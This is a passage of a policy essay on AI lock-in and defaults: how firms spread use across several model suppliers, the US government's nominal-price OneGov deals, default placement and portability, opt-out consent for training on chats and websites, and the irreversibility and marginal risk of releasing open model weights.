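Most large companies use more than one supplier. Costa cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, in which 81 percent used three or more families of models, up from 68 percent a year earlier. The bank JPMorgan built its internal AI portal to work with models from different companies, so as "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, began with only OpenAI's models, then added Anthropic's and Google's after its own tests showed that different models were best at different legal tasks.

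Costa points out that the surveys come from interested parties. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that surveyed executives, has invested in OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) also describes companies using several suppliers, probably because earlier digital transitions made them wary of lock-in. Three of its four authors have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases.

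Usage records are less reassuring than the surveys. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models put over 90 percent of their use on one of them. An executive who reports three models in a survey may be counting two that the firm is only trying out. The records also count models rather than the companies that make them, so a firm using two models may get both from the same company.

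Even a little-used second supplier can protect a company from price increases, because the contract and the security review are already done. If this cuts the cost of moving in the earlier example from 6 to 2, the main supplier can charge only 12 in the second year. Suppliers who expect this will offer a smaller opening discount, so the second supplier is most valuable to a customer who has already taken the discount or was never offered one.

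Switching is even easier for individuals. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 percent of 170 active users of AI chat assistants used at least two. The sample was more technical than the public, and many ordinary users have probably never opened a second app. For people whose assistant has stored little about them, habit may matter more than any difficulty in switching.

### Offers at one dollar

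In August 2025 the three leading American AI companies offered their products to the whole US federal government at nominal prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, arranged the offers under a programme called OneGov. Costa gives the first-year fees as $1 per agency for ChatGPT, $1 for Claude and $0.47 for Gemini, with all three offers made within fifteen days. This was close to the textbook practice of setting a low introductory price in a market with switching costs, except that three suppliers did it at once.

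The offers came up for renewal in autumn 2026. OpenAI replaced its $1 fee with a deal that runs through 2028 and charges by use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). The deal waives the usual licence fee of $15 per user a month and halves the price of usage, and OpenAI made the same offer to state, local and tribal governments (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). Anthropic first extended its $1 deal by a month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then moved to a 40 percent discount on tokens with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). In late October, Google was still selling Gemini for $0.47 per agency, in an offer due to expire on 15 November.

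If 10,000 employees at an agency each used $20 worth of tokens a month at list price, the agency would pay $2.4 million a year, or $1.2 million at half price, for something that cost $1 the year before. Wilkinson writes that agencies were dealing with dependence on promotional prices. The new bills are also hard to forecast, because they depend on how much staff use the tools, and a few heavy users can account for a large part of the total.

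But the renewals only partly followed the textbook pattern. Prices rose from almost nothing but stayed well below list price. Having all three companies under contract probably helped the GSA, because an agency that disliked one company's terms could move to another without a new procurement. Officials put the savings from OneGov at more than $1.6 billion (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). That figure depends on what agencies would have bought otherwise, and many would probably not have paid full price for tools they had never tried.

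A government might also want to leave an AI provider for reasons other than price. Wilkinson notes that Anthropic is in a legal battle with the Pentagon, although it seems to be on good terms with other departments. An agency that had built its work around Claude alone could have to switch because of a dispute it had no part in.

Companies have made similar offers to schools and to whole countries. OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free to American schoolteachers until June 2027, and agreed with Estonia in February 2025 to bring ChatGPT to its secondary schools. In India, OpenAI began giving away a year of ChatGPT Go in November 2025, and the telephone company Reliance Jio offered its customers 18 free months of a paid Google plan. The first free years of ChatGPT Go in India ended in November 2026. OpenAI has data on the share of those users who went on to pay, which would show how well a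 year of habit turns free users into paying ones.

Schools deserve more care than individual users in India, who can take both free offers and drop either. A school district that accepts a free tool trains its teachers on it and plans lessons around it, so its lessons already depend on the tool when it negotiates the next price. Pupils then carry the habit into their first jobs, as typists trained on Remington's keyboard layout did. Government subsidies can also leave customers worse off. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a small subsidy for using AI can lead the supplier to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

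### Default placement

Many people never choose an AI supplier, because an assistant comes with their phone or office software. Microsoft reports more than 20 million paid users of the Copilot assistant in its office programs. Costa thinks this bundling matters more for office software than for models sold through APIs.

The US antitrust case over Google's search business shows how strong a default can be even when changing it takes seconds. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default. Google paid $26.3 billion for such placement in 2021. It would hardly have spent that much if most users changed their settings to choose their own search engine.

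Mehta's remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 also covered Gemini, although the case was about search. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It may not require phone makers to carry Gemini as a condition of getting its app store, or make payments for one of these products depend on the placement of another. It must let partners offer rival AI products. But Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying for default placement, partly because he thought AI companies had become serious competitors to search. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February.

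The one-year limit lets rivals bid for the default every year and leaves the decision to phone makers, who can change the setting for millions of people at once. This opens a market better than waiting for users to act. But the company with the most money can still win every auction. Anthropic or a smaller company would have to outbid Google, which can recover part of the price from search advertising.

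### Making it cheaper to leave

A chatbot's memory of its user is the easiest thing to move to another service. ChatGPT users can already download their conversations, and anyone can ask a chatbot to list what it has stored about them and paste the list into another one. This transfers most of the useful facts, but not the familiarity that comes from long use. The pasted memory would help the new company from the first day, so rivals have good reason to make importing easy, even if the old supplier makes exporting awkward.

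Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A company can now write a connection to its database once and use it with models from all three. The standard does not transfer passwords and access rules, which Taboga still counts among the costs of switching. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter go further and offer many models through a single interface. Demirer and colleagues report a fee of 5.5 percent on the credits that customers buy there, which seems a modest price for being able to switch providers.

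European law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. Regulators have interpreted this to include data from a person's use of a service but not what the company inferred. A chat history would therefore qualify, but a profile the chatbot wrote from it might not. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, from 12 January 2027, bans them from charging for switching. It probably covers many AI services sold through the cloud. Neither law covers the prompts and staff skills that seem to make it hardest for companies to switch, because there is no file to hand over.

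Forcing suppliers to disclose more can hurt customers. In the economic model by Xu and colleagues, a rule requiring full openness can make leaving so easy that the supplier stops offering a low opening price, and customers may lose more from that than they gain later. The problem can disappear when customers' own experience carries over to the next AI model. This favours measures that help customers keep what they have learned, such as tests that run on any AI model, which a company can write without waiting for a law.

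Portability may also affect safety. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled a customer who can monitor a supplier's product for harm. When switching suppliers is expensive, the customer gains little from finding evidence of harm and so monitors less, and the supplier spends less on preventing it. In their worked example, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm from 37 to 27 percent, and adding independent audits brings it to zero. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the percentages themselves mean little. The reasoning suggests that a government buying AI for hospitals or courts should insist on audit rights in the first contract, while it can still easily choose another supplier.

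## Default consent: training on conversations and on the web

Customers who accept a supplier's price usually accept its rules about their data at the same time, and few read those rules. Most chatbot companies train their models on people's conversations unless the user refuses, and developers collect text from websites unless the owner objects. Both are opt-out defaults, whereas an opt-in default would require the company to get permission first.

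### Why most people keep the default

The best-known evidence on default consent comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors, and varied only the default. The share who agreed to donate was 42 percent when people had to opt in, 82 percent when they had to opt out, and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default.

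The same pattern appeared in national registers. About 12 percent of Germans had agreed to donate their organs under an opt-in rule, while more than 99 percent of Austrians counted as donors under an opt-out rule.

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults: changing one takes effort, even if it only means filling in a form; people may read the default as advice from whoever set it; and many never notice that they have a choice. Telling people about the choice is often not enough. The Dutch government wrote to more than 12 million residents asking them to register a decision, but only about 28 percent were registered organ donors.

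But more registered consent does not necessarily lead to more transplants. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out countries had only about 16 percent more deceased donors. Adam Arshad, Benjamin Anderson and Adnan Sharif compared 35 countries in *Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems* (2019). Opt-out countries carried out 63.6 organ transplants per million people and opt-in countries 61.7, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors in many opt-out countries still ask the family, and a transplant needs trained staff and a free intensive care bed.

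A default probably has more effect on chatbot training data than on organ transplants. Doctors often ask a donor's family before taking organs, but when a chatbot user leaves the training setting unchanged, the company can add the conversation to its training data without asking anyone.

The group that had no default also helps in judging whether a default is fair. For organ donation, people agreed at nearly the same rate under the opt-out rule as when they were asked outright. No chatbot company has published that comparison for training. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45 percent thought chatbot companies should never store health information. That question was about storage rather than training, and people often tell surveys that they care more about privacy than their behaviour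 suggests. Still, it would be surprising if 80 percent of them agreed to let a company train on their medical questions.

### What companies do with conversations

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default. For Amazon this is partly an inference, because its written policies did not mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot.

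Anthropic joined the other five that autumn. Until then it had trained on consumer conversations only if the user had chosen to allow it. In August 2025 it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, and existing users had until 8 October to accept them and decide about training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as giving users a choice. Everyone saw a screen about it, but the permission was already switched on, so a person who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) recorded the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

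Anthropic also keeps new or resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, made a similar change in 2026. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would train on what individual users type into its Copilot coding assistant, and on Copilot's answers, unless they opt out. People who had opted out earlier kept that setting. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* (2026), GitHub's product chief said that training on Microsoft employees' data had already led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions.

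Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, found in late September that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default. The ways to opt out differ a good deal. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* compared six chatbots in 2026.

| Chatbot | How to refuse on a personal account | Limits and side effects |
|---|---|---|
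| ChatGPT | A switch under "Data Controls" | Covers new conversations only |
| Claude | A switch under "Privacy" | Anthropic may still use chats flagged for safety to improve its safety systems |
| Gemini | Turn off activity | The user loses saved chat history |
| Microsoft Copilot | A privacy setting | Covers future conversations only |
| Meta AI | No simple switch in the US | People in the EU and UK can object formally |
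| Grok | Two separate settings | One covers chats, the other covers posts on X |

The Gemini arrangement makes someone halfway through a long piece of work choose between keeping the conversation and keeping it out of training. Christakis also found that at least two other companies treat a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out, without warning them.

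Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API unless the organisation chooses to share it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's commercial terms and GitHub's business plans also exclude customers' data from training. The default depends on the kind of contract. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT, or buys the Pro plan from Anthropic or GitHub, is still covered by consumer terms, so King and colleagues are not quite right to call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy and consumers do not. A bank's lawyers read the terms and would refuse to sign if the supplier could train on the bank's data, while a single subscriber has no one to negotiate with.

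### Could one company still change it?

Any of these companies could stop collecting conversations for training by announcing a new policy. Anthropic made the opposite change in about six weeks. No advertisers or software makers depend on the training default, and no law requires it, so it lacks most of what made the historical cases hard to reverse.

Companies still have little reason to abandon default consent. A company that went back to opt-in would lose data that its rivals kept collecting, and would gain customers only if people chose a chatbot for its training policy. Anthropic could reveal how much people care by publishing how many Claude users switched the permission off and how many left in autumn 2025, but it has not done so. A different default can survive if the company earns its money in other ways. King and colleagues mention Apple, which sells devices and does not train its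 AI on user data, and Proton, which sells privacy.

Recent changes have mostly been toward training on users' data, though Roboin Blog's *GitHub to use Copilot data for AI training from April 24* (2026) reports that GitHub had trained on Copilot users' data before and then stopped. If so, companies can change course more than once. I don't expect companies to reverse this on their own, but the norm looks weaker than the one about free access, because most users would not notice if a company abandoned it.

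A legislature could change this default for every company at once. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, would restrict the use of chat logs for training, advertising and profiling. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported in mid-November that the bill was still in committee. Three advocacy groups wrote the model bill it is based on, so other states could introduce the same text.

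### How websites refuse

Websites usually opt out with a text file called robots.txt, which a crawler (a program that collects web pages) reads before it starts. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site they should avoid. To keep out OpenAI's training crawler, the owner names "GPTBot" and disallows the whole site. A newer convention, Content Signals, lets the owner add a line that permits search but refuses AI training. A third, the TDM Reservation Protocol, is mainly for reserving rights under copyright, and few sites use it.

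These signals are requests, and a developer can ignore them, though some companies that sit between websites and their visitors, such as Cloudflare, can block a crawler. A robots.txt file also applies only to the site that hosts it. If a photographer's site refuses training but a magazine that licensed the photograph does not, a crawler can take the copy from the magazine. The file also has no effect on pages that a crawler collected before the owner wrote it.

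In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) measured who makes these refusals. Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that supplies much of the text for AI training, publishes lists of the sites it has visited. In October 2026, Lawenda visited the sites on its lists for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, of which 3.4 million responded. For each refusal, he checked whether the robots.txt file matched the standard file of a web platform or hosting company. A match meant that the platform had probably written it, and he used the platform's documentation to see whether the refusal was on by default. He treated files that matched no other file as individual.

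Few sites refuse. The share ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic, and the difference was mainly due to the platform's default.

| Platform | Setting | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops | Refuses training unless the owner changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
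| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Owner must switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Owner must switch it on | 0.19% |

In the organ-donation experiment, the default roughly doubled the number who agreed. Here the gap is at least 28-fold. Participants in the experiment chose between two answers on a screen, while most of the owners would have had to know that a setting existed and go looking for it. Chatbot settings that people have to find in a menu are more like the owners' situation than the experiment.

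People who choose IdoSell may differ from people who choose Squarespace, which weakens the comparison. But owners' opinions are unlikely to explain the result. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show the refusal appearing on 23 of them between August and September 2026, and it is hard to believe that thousands of shopkeepers changed their minds about AI in the same month. When Lawenda removed Shoptet's template from the Czech figures, the share of sites refusing fell from 3.82 percent to 0.84 percent.

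Some owners may not want what the platform chose for them. A small shop, for example, might be glad to have a chatbot know its products. The owners of large sites decide for themselves more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31 percent refuse. That is a small group, but popular sites were more likely to refuse in all five countries.

Lawenda's lists also miss some refusals, because Common Crawl cannot list a site that blocks its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, which includes such sites, 4.30 percent refused training, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list. Even at the higher rate, more than 95 percent of Slovak sites are open to training, nearly all because they state no preference.

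### What the law treats as consent

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a commercial developer, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use. Reservations for online content must use a method such as "machine-readable means". The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

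European courts have not settled what counts as a reservation. A Hamburg appeals court said it was disputed whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms is enough. An Amsterdam court ruled that a robots.txt file naming only certain AI crawlers was not enough, while a Budapest court accepted robots.txt in a case about a search engine. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Hamburg case for September 2026 and had not ruled by October. A Hungarian court has also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 4 covers training language models.

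It is also unclear whether a refusal counts if a platform made it for the owner. The Hamburg court accepted a reservation that a picture agency had made for a photographer, but the agency and the photographer had a contract. Shoptet's customers may not know that their shops' websites carry a refusal. If courts decided that such defaults don't express the owner's decision, 78 percent of the refusals on the Czech list could lose their legal force.

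American law has no opt-out for authors. Copying is legal without permission if it is "fair use", which judges decide case by case, looking among other things at the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books, and to buy printed books and scan them. He also ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate libraries to keep. Trial judges aren't bound by each other's rulings, and two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training would often be illegal where AI output floods the market for the original works.

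In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claim over the pirated copies, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any model. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

Under Alsup's ruling, a developer's liability depends on how it got the first copy. Buying 500,000 books at $20 each would have cost $10 million before scanning, less than a hundredth of the settlement, and the authors would still have had no say in whether their books were used for training.

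In the United Kingdom, the exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so companies generally need permission to train on copyright works there. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, much like the European rule. Musicians and writers campaigned against it, and ministers backed away from it as their preferred option. British law is stricter than American law, but developers can avoid it by training elsewhere. Getty Images dropped its main training claim against the British company Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that Stability's model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's pictures.

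Courts also disagree on that. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics.

### What an opt-out cannot undo

ChatGPT users who opt out of training keep their new conversations from being used, and a website can edit its robots.txt to block future visits from crawlers that obey it. Neither step changes a model that has already been trained on the data. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but this doesn't affect models already trained on them. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says that people's rights to object or to have data deleted are limited and that acting on requests about the training dataset is complex.

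The difficulty comes from how models learn. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a program takes one batch of text at a time and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would make the model better at predicting that batch, so no set of weights holds a particular person's conversation.

An engineer who had recorded the adjustment caused by one conversation could not undo the conversation's effect by subtracting that adjustment, because later adjustments depend on it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example it sees. A first example of 8 moves the weight to 4, and a second example of 2 moves it back to 3. Without the first example, the weight would have ended at 1, but subtracting the first adjustment of 4 from 3 gives −1. In a real model, millions of later adjustments depend on the earlier one.

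The only sure way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to train again without it, which takes about as much computation as the original training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that takes less. The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that used it. The saving disappears when many people ask. After 100 requests from random users, there is about a nine in ten chance that all 20 models need retraining. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which would seriously weaken a language model.

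Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer produces the unwanted information. It is hard to tell whether they remove the information or only hide it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They used several methods to make a model forget a set of facts, then retrained it briefly on some of those facts and asked about the others. The model recovered 88 percent of its original accuracy on the others, which means most of the information was still in the model.

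The problem is less permanent than it may sound, because companies replace their models often. A company that stopped training on conversations today could be serving models free of them within a few years. It would have to train the new models from scratch, leave out the old conversations, and avoid training on text its older models wrote, which can carry over what those models learned. A developer that has published its weights cannot undo the earlier training this way, because other people keep copies of the old models.

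The effect of a single conversation is also usually tiny. Models are most likely to repeat text that appears many times in their training data, such as a famous book, and a private chat normally appears once. The risk is greatest for something rare and identifiable, like an unpublished idea with a distinctive name. Christakis asked five chatbots about that risk, and all called it very low or extremely low but also advised precautions such as calling the idea "Concept X".

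King and colleagues count three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its models as well as its data. The cases involved a photo app, a weight-loss company and a pharmacy chain's facial recognition, and none involved a large language model developer. Deleting a model behind a service that a billion people use every week would be much more drastic, and regulators would face strong opposition from customers who had done nothing wrong.

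### Who benefits from having collected first

Early developers trained their models when most of the web was open. Lawenda cites a 2024 audit that found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to three training collections, but on only 3.4 percent of a random sample. A new developer that obeys robots.txt therefore starts without some of the largest sources, while its older rivals may still hold copies from before the restrictions. Stricter rules on collection, even if well justified, would widen that gap unless they also covered old copies.

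Licensing deals have a similar effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta say they license data, and Google has a deal with Reddit. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists such partnerships as one of three sources of data for its models, along with public text from the internet and material from its own researchers. A publisher paid by two or three large companies has good reason to deny access to everyone else, and a start-up may be unable to afford the same terms. The $3,000 a book in the Anthropic settlement may also become a reference price, although it was compensation for piracy, not a fee for permission.

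Big publishers can charge AI companies for permission to train on their data, but the owner of a small shop or someone who talks to a chatbot about an illness cannot. If licensing spreads, the people with the most valuable data will be paid for it, and publishers will have less reason to campaign against the opt-out default that still applies to everyone else.

Chat companies also hold many past conversations that a rule about new ones would not affect. If a Claude user accepted the new terms in October 2025 and stopped allowing training a year later, Anthropic could keep up to a year of their chats until 2030 or 2031, unless the user deleted them. The New Jersey bill would generally limit how long companies can keep chat logs to two years, which would reduce the number of stored conversations even if users never found the training setting.

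## Open weights: what a release makes permanent

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so publishing is harder to reverse than any price or privacy setting. How much that matters depends on what people can do with the copies and whether another developer would soon have published an equivalent model.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that offers a model through an app or an API runs every request on computers it controls. This gives it several powers over how people use the model. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses nearly all of those powers over that copy.

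| Power | While the developer hosts the model | Over a copy that someone has downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Can look for patterns of abuse in users' requests | Cannot see what anyone asks |
| Updating | Can fix a flaw for every user at once | Can publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Revoking access | Can close an abuser's account | Has no account to close |
| Withdrawing | Can shut the model down for everyone | Can take down its own download page |
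| Labelling output | Can mark text or images as AI-made | Cannot stop users from removing the mark |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a real obstacle for casual users. Determined users can still get it from anyone who kept a copy.

The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Separate software that checks requests and answers helps stop a hosted chatbot from assisting with a cyberattack, but that software stays on the developer's servers. A downloaded model has only its training to refuse, which other people can undo by training it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to do this. Researchers have also defeated methods for making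 a model forget dangerous knowledge, using as few as ten unrelated examples. Ordinary users don't need these skills, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to be the most durable safeguard. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though the model may lose some useful abilities. A user can still give the model the missing knowledge in a document.

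Weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as Lv (2026) reported in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Judging by its name, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 30 Nvidia H100 chips. Most people will use such a model through a company that hosts it, which a government can regulate. Few people without substantial funding can run a private copy, which reduces the danger, but the criminal groups and governments that worry security officials most still can.

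Developers keep some legal control through the licence, and some use it to set commercial thresholds. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, asked companies to display the name Kimi K2 in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. These thresholds let almost everyone use a model freely while giving the developer some control over the largest companies. They don't stop anyone willing to break a licence, and Tse and colleagues note that people often leave out use restrictions when they upload modified versions.

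### A release, a habit and a national policy

A developer cannot undo a release of weights, but it can stop releasing them and later start again. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, kept GPT-4's private, and then published those of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and it needed no one else's agreement for either change.

A government can also change course, but only through law or pressure on companies. Tech Policy Press notes that Beijing certainly could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) attributes a substantial part of the success of Chinese open models to state support and warns that this support may not continue.

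A government that allows open releases in 2026 could therefore still restrict the stronger models of 2028. It could do very little about the 2026 models, so whether it can safely wait depends on how dangerous those models already are.

If every developer stopped releasing open weights tomorrow, people would keep the models they have, but those models would stay useful to some people for longer than to others. A software company would soon want something better, because its competitors would be paying for newer closed models. A criminal could be satisfied for longer, because a model that can break into a hospital's outdated computers will still be able to do so in five years if the hospital hasn't updated them.

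### Bringing a capability forward

Suppose a developer is considering whether to publish a model that could help criminals break into computers. If nobody else would ever publish one as good, the release adds all the harm people do with the model that they could not have done without it. If another developer would publish an equivalent in three months, the release only makes that harm possible three months early. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

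The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of the interval. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Bengio and colleagues, using 2025 data, had estimated a gap of about a year across many benchmarks. The estimates use different tests, so they don't reliably show how fast open models are catching up, but the general gap has probably narrowed.

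If the maker of the best closed model published its weights today, open models would therefore reach that level about three months sooner in general ability and six or seven months sooner in cybersecurity. The gain is usually smaller when the companies that do publish weights release a model. Going by Raschka's figures, American open models would have matched K3.1 Pro about three months later if Moonshot had kept it private, and another Chinese developer might well have done so sooner. Publishing a model weaker than the best open one does not make any level of ability openly available sooner.

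Suppose that criminals with unguarded copies of the best closed model could do an extra $10 million of damage a month. Over ten years that comes to $1.2 billion. But if an equally capable open model would have appeared after six and a half months anyway, releasing the weights now adds $65 million of damage, about a twentieth as much.

The benefits of a release also shrink if a similar model would soon have come out anyway. If a release saves small businesses $20 million a month and an equally good open model was six and a half months away, only $130 million of the savings are due to the release. Defenders of open weights who call the harm temporary because someone else would soon have published a similar model cannot fairly count the gain to competition as permanent.

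The timing argument depends on another developer publishing. Two developers with equally capable models can each truthfully say that withholding their own model would change nothing because the other would publish, but if both withheld, the capability would stay on servers where someone can monitor it. The argument gets weaker as more developers put conditions on release, because each then has less reason to assume the others will publish.

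The extreme case is a capability that nobody else would release. A model trained on rare data about dangerous viruses might have one, since a rival could match its general ability without matching that skill. The cybersecurity gap already differs from the general gap, which shows that one average can hide large differences between fields.

Harm done within the interval also counts in full, and some of it would be permanent. For example, suppose defenders have early access to a closed model and need eight months to fix the flaws it reveals. If an open model with the same skill appears after six and a half months, attackers have six weeks to exploit the remaining flaws. If it appears after three months, they have five months, and if the developer publishes the weights on the first day, they have all eight. A narrower gap between closed and open models makes each open release look less important,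 because the release brings the capability forward by less time, but it also gives defenders less warning.

The problem may be worse in biology. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If that is right, a release that brings the danger forward by three months also leaves three months less to work on vaccines, and deaths from an outbreak during that time could not be reversed. Amodei presents this as a worry that testing should settle, not as a measured result.

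Releases can also shorten the interval. Open weights let researchers with less money build on the strongest models without paying to train one. If each release helps the next developer finish a month sooner, the time saved adds up, and after several rounds new models arrive months earlier than they otherwise would have. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, which would add to both the benefits and the risks.

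### How the norm moved in 2026

Most of the strongest open models in 2026 came from China. In August, according to Lv, Chinese developers were increasingly publishing the weights of their flagship models. Chinese companies therefore largely determine how good the best downloadable models are, and American companies and officials spent much of the year arguing over how to respond.

The argument intensified in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)). On 24 July a large group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*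 (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and Amazon.

OpenAI also signed the letter, although two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's more critical position. Many signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them, and cloud companies rent out those chips.

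Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Critics of such proposals, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, call them regulatory capture, because small developers would find the tests harder to afford than Anthropic would. Amodei responded by proposing to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would protect most small developers but not one that catches up with the leaders.

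The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found that nobody admitted to leading the campaign against open models. The two sides disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from unguarded models. The signatories argue that defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and that a broad community finds flaws sooner, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers would gain more. Both could be right about different fields, since defenders can repair software within days of finding a flaw but can't produce a vaccine that fast.

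In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised a different concern, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They named Airbnb, DoorDash (which had signed the July letter) and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Their warning about removal is about the difficulty of switching models and has little to do with the permanence of weights, since a company can delete its own copy of Kimi in a minute.

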